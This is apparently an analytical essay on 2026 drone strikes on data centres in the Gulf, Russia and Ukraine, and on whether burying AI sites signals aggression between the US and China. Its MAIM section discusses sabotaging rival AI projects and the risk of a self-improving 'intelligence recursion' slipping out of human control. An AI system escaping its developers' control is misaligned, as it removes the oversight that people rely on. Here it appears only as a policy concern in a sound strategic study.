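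Diplomacy had not resolved the matter by early December. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said war could resume at any moment but a settlement was possible if Trump aimed to prevent an Iranian bomb, according to Iran International's *Araghchi tells Tucker Carlson war could erupt 'at any moment'* (2026). On the same day, Mohammad Eslami, the current head of the AEOI, said the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had not permitted nuclear negotiations. Naharnet's *Iran nuclear chief says supreme leader has not allowed nuclear talks* (2026) reports this statement and quotes Eslami as saying "go and hit that mountain" in reply to the threats against Pickaxe Mountain.

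Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had said at the end of October that Iran's leaders had made "no new decision" about nuclear weapons. They were discussing whether to keep their pre-war doctrine if war broke out again, so another attack meant to prevent an Iranian bomb could help persuade them to build one.

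## Data centres hardened after attacks in the Gulf and Russia

While American and Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran in March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centres in two neighbouring states. Ukrainian drones hit several more in Russia that October. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Russia are now considering putting some of their computing underground. Observers can therefore follow any move underground from the first proposals, which they could not do with Iran's older tunnels.

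### Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites

In the March strikes, drones hit two sites in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, and damaged a third in Bahrain by striking nearby. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting (quoted in The National, 2026). Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region, according to Fortune (2026). In September AWS said it could not restore data held only at two of the sites. Most customers had recovered by using backups or copies elsewhere (Council on Foreign Relations, *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*).

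Iran described the sites as military targets. Its Fars news agency said Iran had deliberately hit the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's armed forces. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions, but this does not show that the military used the damaged buildings.

News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reports another Iranian strike there at the start of April, after which Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire. The Revolutionary Guards then claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, though IntelliNews (2026) noted that there was no independent confirmation. According to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, the Guards later said they had attacked Amazon in Bahrain in retaliation for American strikes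 on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, Iran. AWS did not confirm this claim.

### Russian and Ukrainian strikes

Russia began its own attacks on data centres in late September. On 25 September it damaged a Datagroup centre in Kyiv, but the company's services kept running from backup sites. The next day it hit a Cosmonova centre, which had to shut down, interrupting several television channels. Russia's defence ministry said such centres processed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, and joked about a "digital detox" (Meduza, *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’*, 2026). Within about two weeks Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies.

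Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine along with taxi, payment and cloud services. Drones struck its data centres at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. "We hit back," President Volodymyr Zelensky said after the first strike, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). Ukraine then hit centres belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and the social network VKontakte. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six centres, but in four days it lost two completely and part of a third, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) and Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

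The outages spread well beyond Yandex. Russian arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings, people with diabetes lost access to glucose monitoring services, and users in Central Asia could not order taxis. The centres hit in October held about 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By November Yandex had restored access to about 97 per cent of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest.

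The effect on AI is less clear. The damaged centres housed all three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its models. The Council on Foreign Relations expected a setback because sanctions make it hard for Russia to replace the supercomputers' American chips. Yandex later moved all three machines to another site, which suggests at least some of the hardware survived. Zelensky also credited the strikes with reducing the number of pro-Kremlin bots on social media. But Allnutt (2026), in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*, reports that researchers attributed the fall in automated traffic mostly to Yandex's web crawlers, the programs that index pages for its search engine.

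### What has been built and what is only under discussion

The state-linked Emirati company G42 is building a 5-gigawatt AI campus with American partners. The original plan put everything on one 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. In September six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the authorities were revising the plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The campus would probably become a network of centres across the country, some of them underground. Officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Other likely changes included blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and air defences. Reuters could not determine how close the new plan was to completion.

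In late October, Russia's digital development ministry approved recommendations on data centres. According to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026), a task force graded centres by the harm their loss would cause. The top grade covers centres where damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. The ministry wants new top-grade centres to be built underground or in bunkers, and it wants operators to make existing centres harder to see from the air.

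Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, is discussing an underground data centre with the mining company Nornickel, which knows how to build and run deep mines. A Rostelecom source described burial as the last of three levels of protection, after keeping a backup copy and spreading services over several distant sites (Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026)). A consultant quoted by the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026) estimated an underground centre would cost 30 to 40 per cent more than a comparable surface one. Russia already has an underground data centre in a former Soviet military bunker at Korolyov, near Moscow.

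The proposals have reached very different stages:

| Measure | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|
| Moving Yandex's three supercomputers | Complete |
| Anti-drone netting at Russian data centres | Installation has begun |
| First phase of the Emirati campus, with some protection from air attack | Under construction; the whole phase costs $30 billion |
| Spreading the rest of the campus across the UAE | Likely, but no final plan reported |
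| Emirati centres underground or inside mountains | Under consideration |
| New Russian strategic centres underground or in bunkers | A ministry recommendation |
| Rostelecom and Nornickel's underground centre | Talks between the companies |
| Russian centres in open-pit coal mines, with parks on top as camouflage | One regional governor's proposal |

Neither Reuters nor Meduza reports that anyone has started digging or set aside money for the underground centres, so the known spending is above ground. G42 said only that work was "progressing as planned" and that it kept the project's details under review.

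### Applying the tests

The timing test is clearest in the UAE. Before the war, the Emirates planned a vast data-centre campus in the open, and officials began reviewing the plan soon after Iran started firing at Gulf states. There is no comparable evidence of what Iran would have built at Fordow without a threat. In Russia, Valery Yermakov of Rostelecom called for a "doomsday" backup centre on the day Ukraine hit Sberbank's site, and said the idea would have been unimaginable some time ago (Meduza, *Russian telecom operator Rostelecom proposes ‘doomsday’ backup data center to restore services*, 2026).

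Russia had invaded Ukraine and struck Ukrainian data centres before Ukraine struck Russian ones, so the timing test is no more conclusive for Russia than it was for Germany's rocket works near Nordhausen.

The Emirati plans cover a fairly broad range of infrastructure. Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, reports that parts of Dubai's new main airport may also go underground. Russia's recommendations cover government, regional and corporate data centres, but propose burial only for new strategic ones. Iran's regulations grade sites in much the same way, so a narrow choice of what to bury may simply reflect the cost of digging.

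The contents test is harder to apply than it looks from the list of outages, because the attacks interrupted mostly commercial services, and those might stay on the surface. Sites in the Emirati mountains would hold the most sensitive data, and ServerNews names state bodies and large companies as the likely customers of a Russian underground centre. A rival that looked only at the buried sites would see a system used more by government and the military than the one the drones hit. None of this computing is suited only to offensive use, but the buildings, like a centrifuge hall, could serve civilian or military purposes. Two of the Yandex sites handled both everyday cloud services and AI training, and no one could tell those uses apart from a photograph of the roof.

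Russia has been surprisingly open about its intentions and has publicly discussed where it might camouflage its data centres. The UAE has said less, and Reuters relied on anonymous sources. The site of the campus, near an air base that hosts American troops, was not public until April, when Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of it. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The video gives the UAE good reason to keep its next location secret. In both countries, newspaper reports of a plan are much weaker evidence than an inspection of a finished hall would be.

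The tests suggest that fear explains most of the hardening, though other motives may affect its form. Ukraine limited its losses by keeping critical data in allied European countries, whereas Russian law required companies to store data at home. Burial is more attractive to a government that will not put copies abroad. A decree by President Vladimir Putin has since allowed a government commission to authorise the use of foreign data centres, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026). The decree also makes operators reserve 10 per cent of their capacity in case the state needs it, so the emergency has increased the state's control over private computing. Rostelecom could sell space in the centre it recommends, so, like the Guards' construction company in Iran, it may still favour digging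 after the danger has passed.

### Whether rivals have taken the hardening as aggression

The spiral would continue only if Iran or Ukraine took the new protection as a sign of hostile plans and responded with further threats. The reports on the Emirati and Russian plans describe no such reaction. Iran threatened the Emirati campus in April, five months before Reuters revealed the redesign. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, but the Council on Foreign Relations' account does not link this warning to the hardening. The available evidence therefore covers only the first half of the spiral, in which an attack frightens a state into protecting itself.

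Russia and Ukraine escalated by attacking each other's data centres. But Ukraine was responding to strikes it had suffered, so its attacks can be explained without assuming that it misread a defensive measure.

War also makes the second half hard to observe, because enemies already fighting have little left to learn about each other's hostility. Suppose Ukraine is 99 per cent sure that Russia is expansionist, and that an expansionist state under attack would bury its data centres with probability 0.9 and a security-seeking one with probability 0.7. Seeing Russia dig would then raise Ukraine's estimate only to about 99.2 per cent. A tunnel could change a rival's opinion much more in peacetime, when the rival is still undecided.

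The Gulf is the more likely place for a hostile reaction, because Iran pressures its neighbours by exploiting their vulnerability. NDTV's *Iran Claims It Attacked Amazon Data Centre In Bahrain* reports Iran's statement that it may attack any facility in the region that the US military uses for strikes on Iran. If the UAE's most valuable computing were safe inside a mountain, this threat would be less effective, and the Emirates might feel freer to host American forces. From Tehran's point of view, Jervis's warning that protection can shield hostile acts would then apply, even if the Emiratis had dug purely out of fear.

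### What attackers wanted from these sites

The attackers said they struck the centres because they supported enemy forces, or in retaliation for earlier attacks. None of them claimed to be stopping a decisive new capability. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. These sites were valuable mainly because banks, shops and government offices depended on them every day.

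Such targets are easier to protect without burial. A bank that keeps a second copy of its records in another country can recover when drones destroy the first, as many AWS customers did. Where burial is necessary, protection against drones takes much less rock than protection against bombers, because drones carry lighter explosive loads, though even these can cause lasting damage to an unprotected data centre. Unnamed sources told the Russian newspaper Vedomosti that underground centres could withstand drones and certain missile strikes, whereas Iran's buried nuclear sites face bombs as heavy as the GBU-57. An observer who found a data centre under 100 metres of granite would therefore have to work out which weapon its owner expected, and could not tell from these wars.

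The attackers also had many other targets. Ukraine has bombed oil refineries and the warehouses of Russia's largest online shops, and could return to them if Russia buried its data centres. Ukraine would lose one way of hurting the Russian economy, but it would face no deadline like the one Barak saw at Fordow, so it would have little reason to attack before the digging was finished. A government that believed one AI site was about to give its rival a decisive advantage could not prevent that by bombing a refinery instead.

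## Hardened AI sites in the rivalry between the United States and China

The United States and China are the countries most likely to have this fear about each other, because their companies train most of the leading AI models. Both governments have to consider that one of these models could become artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do a wide variety of tasks as well as people, or superintelligence, which would vastly outperform them. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation.

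### Why MAIM needs vulnerable sites

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain the reasoning behind AI deterrence and answer its critics. Their main concern is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation builds the next. They think a state that started one could pull far enough ahead to overcome its rivals' nuclear forces, or could lose control of the AI systems. Either prospect would give rivals a reason to intervene. They might begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and finally damage the data centre physically.

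MAIM threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to punish the rival afterward as nuclear deterrence does. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American preemption of Iran's nuclear work, so it is closer to Barak's plan for Fordow than to Obama's warning against a breakout. The threat fails if a state can shield its chips, power supply and software, because its rivals could then no longer stop the project by sabotage.

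MAIM's proponents therefore want states to leave their AI projects somewhat exposed. They advise against hardening that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. They want large data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people, and want states to accept some outside verification. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival refuses transparency and talks, and hardens its project even after others have begun to escalate, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could consider stronger action.

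The threat of sabotage itself weakens this inference. In the same passage, Hendrycks and Khoja predict that the threat would force an aggressive rival to spend heavily on hardening even if nobody carried it out, and they count this as an advantage because the rival would have less to spend on research. But a rival that was only frightened would pay for hardening too, so, as with Iran's tunnels, digging that follows a threat is weaker evidence of ambition. Defenders of MAIM could answer that a state that is not racing for superintelligence has nothing to fear, but this is true only if the state trusts its rival to distinguish an intelligence recursion from an ordinary training run and to leave the ordinary one alone.

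### What the critics dispute

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. A buried site would be less alarming if Wildeford and Delaney are right, because a rival that saw it could usually wait and still catch up.

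Wildeford and Delaney also object that sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation, and that it can be hard to know who carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not require the victim to know, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who is behind it. However, anonymous sabotage makes reassurance much harder. If a training run fails and its owner cannot tell a software fault from an attack, no rival can credibly promise that the attacks will stop, so the owner's safest course is to harden the site against everyone.

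Jason Ross Arnold warns that outsiders can see little of a rival's progress and that a sudden jump in capability could catch them unprepared. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this is dangerous but attribute the danger to the race rather than to MAIM. Either way, an observer who cannot see the research will probably give more weight to what satellite images show, such as concrete, guards and excavated rock.

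Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or suffers sabotage. If so, the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt, and hardening may be its best choice whatever its aims. David Abecassis warns that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a rival would have to act before the recursion began, when it might have little evidence except the building.

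### The CNAS proposal and its reception in China

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, brought the idea of striking Chinese data centres to wide attention. Jacob Stokes, an American analyst who had worked on national security under President Obama, wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive. He considers what the American and Chinese governments would each do if both were pursuing AGI, one was close to it, one had it, or both had it.

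One of the report's nine recommendations is that officials rehearse an American intervention against a Chinese AGI project, to work out what would justify it and what form it could take. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. None calls for an attack, but *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also discusses sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, and thinks that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. A French trade site's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des* … reports that Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

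At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that American defence and intelligence agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Stokes therefore wants Washington to plan for strikes in case China is about to reach AGI first, but this falls well short of recommending one. The owner of a Chinese data centre may still not be reassured, because planning an attack includes choosing targets.

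The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) described the proposal as extremely reckless and objected that Stokes was using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. According to the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網 (*華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*), Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of a Chinese state newspaper, threatened that China would answer an attack on its data centres with missiles against the American mainland. These reactions are not Chinese policy, just as Stokes's report is not American policy, but they show how the proposal looks to Chinese commentators.

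### A decisive lead inside a mountain

Suppose satellite images showed China moving its largest training site into a mountain and building a separate power supply for it. An American official would have a serious argument that China was preparing for a decisive lead.

Digging would cost China time in a race where the gap is a matter of months. Hendrycks and Khoja expect protection against sabotage to "trade off heavily with competitiveness", so a company that wanted only to sell AI services would probably avoid it. The money also suggests how much the owner values the site. Let C be the cost of the site on the surface, r the share that burial adds to the cost, V what the site is worth to its owner, and d the amount by which burial lowers the chance of losing it. Burial is worth paying for when

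d × V > r × C

The consultant's estimate for Russian data centres suggests an r of about 0.35. If burial lowers the chance of loss by 5 percentage points, the owner must value the site at more than seven times what it cost. A government that expected the site to produce a decisive advantage might well do so. (For an AI site the added share may be smaller, because chips make up much of the cost, but the delay would be an additional expense.)

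Burial would also give rivals less warning. A state could start an intelligence recursion in a hall that others could not see into or easily disable. When Iran enriched uranium at Fordow, it still needed perhaps another year to turn the material into a usable bomb, and its main rivals already had nuclear weapons. A recursion, by contrast, might widen a state's lead while rivals were still debating the evidence, so on this view, rivals that waited for proof could lose the chance to act on it.

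A Chinese official could make the same argument about an American site, with better evidence of intent. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They say most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. If one of these companies moved its largest site underground, observers in Beijing would not have to infer its ambitions from the construction, because they would already have statements like these.

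The argument depends on how much power such a lead would bring. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because its owner would still have to find uses that worked and were worth the cost. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* includes the argument that a military AGI would not protect a country from an enemy's nuclear weapons, as long as hiding and launching them remained easier than finding and stopping them. If that is right, the United States and China could still deter each other by threatening punishment, and neither would need to keep the other's data centres within reach of attack. MAIM's proponents fear that superintelligence would end this mutual deterrence. Much of the dispute about buried AI sites therefore depends on a forecast about nuclear forces, which satellite imagery cannot settle.

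### Reasons for a frightened state to dig

A Chinese planner who did not seek dominance would also have reasons to build underground. American bombers attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media then expressed concern that China's underground nuclear sites were vulnerable to similar strikes. Nine months after the American strikes, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres. American authors have since explained in print why a state might sabotage Chinese AI projects, and Stokes has asked agencies to consider how it could be done.

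The chips are another reason to bury a site. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the supply chains for the best AI hardware as so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A country that might not be able to buy replacements has more to lose from a single raid. In the formula, a threat raises d. Once the planner thinks burial would lower the chance of losing the site by 40 percentage points, the cost of rebuilding justifies the expense, even if the planner expects no decisive lead.

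Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers aimed to make use of AI and "not to achieve AGI". CNAS is more cautious, describing AGI as a rising priority for Beijing but not the central aim it is in Silicon Valley. Both judgements lower the probability that a hardened Chinese site would be a bid for superintelligence. However, they are estimates of present policy, which could change well before such a site was finished.

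If the planner digs and American officials take the tunnel as the confirmation that MAIM's proponents describe, the same loop would follow as with a buried enrichment plant, but it would end in greater danger. The United States could bomb Iran without risking a nuclear reply, but a strike on China would carry that risk even if Hu's threat was bluster. An American government that compares the losses from each kind of mistake would have to count that risk among the losses from being too firm.

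### Power, heat and the limits of burial

A large AI site is much harder to protect with rock than a centrifuge hall because it needs far more power. The largest operating AI data centre is Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the computing equipment at Colossus 2 could draw 946 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Iran designed Fordow to hold roughly 3,000 centrifuges, which would need less than 1 megawatt in total, even at a high estimate of 300 watts each.

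Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves as heat, because a chip moves nothing and stores almost no energy. The surrounding rock could not absorb this heat for long. In one day, 946 megawatts would warm a cube of granite 125 metres on each side by about 20 degrees Celsius, even if the heat spread evenly through it. Water could carry the heat out, but if it warmed by 10 degrees on its way through the hall, the pumps would have to move about 23 tonnes of it every second. The pipes could run through the rock, but the towers or radiators that release the heat would have to stand outside.

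To power the site, an owner could bring in electricity by cable from the grid or burn gas beside the mountain, but either way an attacker could also target the transformers, pipelines or turbines. Putting a power station underground would add to the heat that the surface equipment has to release.

An attacker could therefore stop a buried site without reaching the chips, because the machines would have to shut down within minutes if the cooling failed. This would be functional defeat, and as with a collapsed tunnel entrance, the owner could repair the damage or keep spare equipment. Burial would limit an attacker to interrupting the chips' work instead of destroying them. Cyberattacks, infiltration and a blockade of chip supplies would also remain possible. Burial alone would not let a state escape MAIM, but burial combined with good computer security and stocks of spare parts might come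 fairly close.

The heat also makes a large site hard to hide. Satellites can detect warm cooling equipment, and new power lines show roughly how much electricity a site can use. An observer could probably tell that a mountain held something on the scale of Colossus 2, but not what it was computing.

Hendrycks and Khoja think data centres for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, are too large and too hot to bury easily. They name no buried frontier site in either country, and the summary of Stokes's report mentions none. Colossus 2 is above ground. A buried frontier site could still exist, since a smaller one would be easier to conceal. More ordinary data centres have been built underground. The Chinese internet company Tencent opened one in hillside tunnels in Guizhou province in 2018, years before anyone proposed MAIM. It was neither a reply to American threats nor a preparation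 for AGI, so it would be a mistake to assume that every such tunnel is one or the other.

### Applying the tests to computing

Someone used to judging enrichment plants would have to change several habits in order to judge an AI site.

| | Enrichment plant | Large AI site |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can measure | The share of uranium-235 in a sample | Power use and the number of chips |
| Sign of weapons use | Enrichment far above the level for reactor fuel | No comparable physical sign |
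| Can the owner copy the product? | No | Yes |
| What burial leaves exposed | Entrances, air and a modest power supply | Entrances, very large power and cooling equipment |
| Main reasons for secrecy | Fear of attack, or a hidden weapons programme | The same two, and fear of theft |

The contents test works least well for AI sites. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few civilian uses, and inspectors can find traces of it in dust. The same AI chips can answer customers' questions and help design a weapon on the same day, and neither use leaves a residue. Even an inspector who counted every chip would know only how much work the site could do. The flow of data might give a clue, since a site that serves the public exchanges data with millions of users, whereas an intelligence recursion could run almost entirely inside the building. But an ordinary training run could too, which means that low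 outside traffic would not prove a bid for dominance.

Copies of a trained model can survive a strike on the data centre that produced it. Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes at a common level of precision, which fits on a portable drive. Destroying Iran's enriched uranium would force Iran to make more, but an attacker who destroyed a data centre after training ended would have to assume that the owner had stored a copy of the weights elsewhere. Bombing could still limit how much the owner used the model, because running it takes chips, and a great many on the scale that a recursion requires. A government that wanted to prevent the model from existing would have to strike before training ended, on weaker evidence.

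The risk of theft gives owners a reason for secrecy that is unrelated to bombing. Hendrycks and Khoja judge security at most AI laboratories to be so poor that well-resourced states can get at their information. Chan testified at a House committee hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", and CNAS recommends preparing to steal from China in turn. Guards, closed networks and a ban on visitors would be sensible precautions in either country, but under the openness test they would make it look as if the site's owner had something to hide.

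The timing test may already be of little use. Any frontier site that China or the United States started to bury now would come after MAIM and the attacks in Iran and the Gulf, and either an expansionist government or a frightened one could cite those events as its reason. Digging speed may be better evidence of a government's motives than the starting date. Iran's hall in Pickaxe Mountain was unfinished after six years, and a government planning a sprint to superintelligence is unlikely to want to wait that long. Unless a tunnel already exists, burial suits a state that expects a long contest.

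The number of AI sites a state buries is also a poor guide to its motives. Few countries could afford to put more than one or two gigawatt sites under rock, and under MAIM, states threaten the most advanced projects. A state that buried only its largest training site would be protecting the one that others had talked of sabotaging. Leaving its banks, power stations and government networks unprotected would be more informative, because a country that feared a general war would want to keep those running.

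The response test remains the most useful, but it should focus on measures that only make sense against an attack from the air, such as deeper halls and spare cooling towers behind blast walls. If a rival withdrew its threats to bomb, a security-seeking owner would still need guards and closed networks to keep thieves out, so keeping only those would not support the deterrence reading. That reading would gain some support if the measures against air attack continued long after credible reassurance.

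### Protecting a site without alarming a rival

An owner can choose protection that works better against some attackers than others. Thicker roofs and nets can stop small drones, and strict controls on staff and networks can stop thieves, while leaving the site vulnerable to a great power. Stored copies of the weights protect the owner's past work. A government that limited itself to these measures would give up some safety so that its rival could still sabotage the site, which is roughly what MAIM's proponents ask. This would be hard to explain to the public, and a government that thought an attack likely might refuse.

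Location can also protect AI sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes where to build frontier AI infrastructure as increasingly a strategic choice, and raises the question of which assets and workloads belong in which countries and on what conditions. The United States could keep its most sensitive training at home and leave ordinary commercial work in the Gulf, where Iranian drones can reach it. That would reduce the need to bury facilities, but it would also concentrate the most valuable work in a few places, and Beijing might see it as preparation for conflict.

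A state that decides to bury a site could declare the plan before it starts digging. The declaration might give the location, the power supply and the intended number of chips. A rival could check the location and power supply by satellite, because heat and power lines are hard to conceal. Iran told inspectors about Fordow only when the plant was well advanced, which made its explanation less credible. An early declaration would remove one common reason for suspecting the owner's aims, though it would not reveal them.

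Limits on how a site is used would help more, if others could verify them. Hendrycks and Khoja mention two methods: AI-assisted inspections of data centres and chips that report their location. In principle, inspection software could examine a site's records and report to the other side only whether the owner had broken an agreed limit, such as a ban on fully autonomous AI research. Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the software and that the records were complete.

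The agreement that left Fordow inside its mountain required Iran to remove pipes that could link one cascade to the next. An agreement on AI sites could similarly restrict the fast connections between underground halls, because training a very large model requires many thousands of chips to exchange data at great speed. Each hall would still be useful for smaller jobs. The owner could restore the connections later, as Iran restarted enrichment at Fordow, but inspectors would probably notice.

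All of these measures face the conflict between transparency and security that Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman describe in *The Manhattan Trap*. What an owner shows to prove restraint can also help a rival, as when an inspector learns how the cooling works and therefore where to aim an attack. The conflict is sharper for AI than for enrichment, because a rival that obtained a copy of the weights would have the product itself, and one that learned a new training method could use it at once. Burying the site could ease part of the problem, as it did at Fordow, by letting the owner show it to inspectors without making it easy to destroy, but it would not stop an inspector from stealing a file.

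Specialists disagree about whether the two governments should attempt an agreement. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of one in June but argued for a détente built on AI arms control. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose such arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes the view that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, and a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would help distinguish military uses from civilian ones. Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats of sabotage to push states towards verification, since governments will not accept inspections without a strong reason. But the same threats also give states a reason to build underground, which a government can do without anyone else's consent.

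CNAS notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The two governments could use it to discuss a modest step, a promise to declare any underground AI site before work begins. Such a promise would be easier to agree on while neither side has a partly built site to defend.
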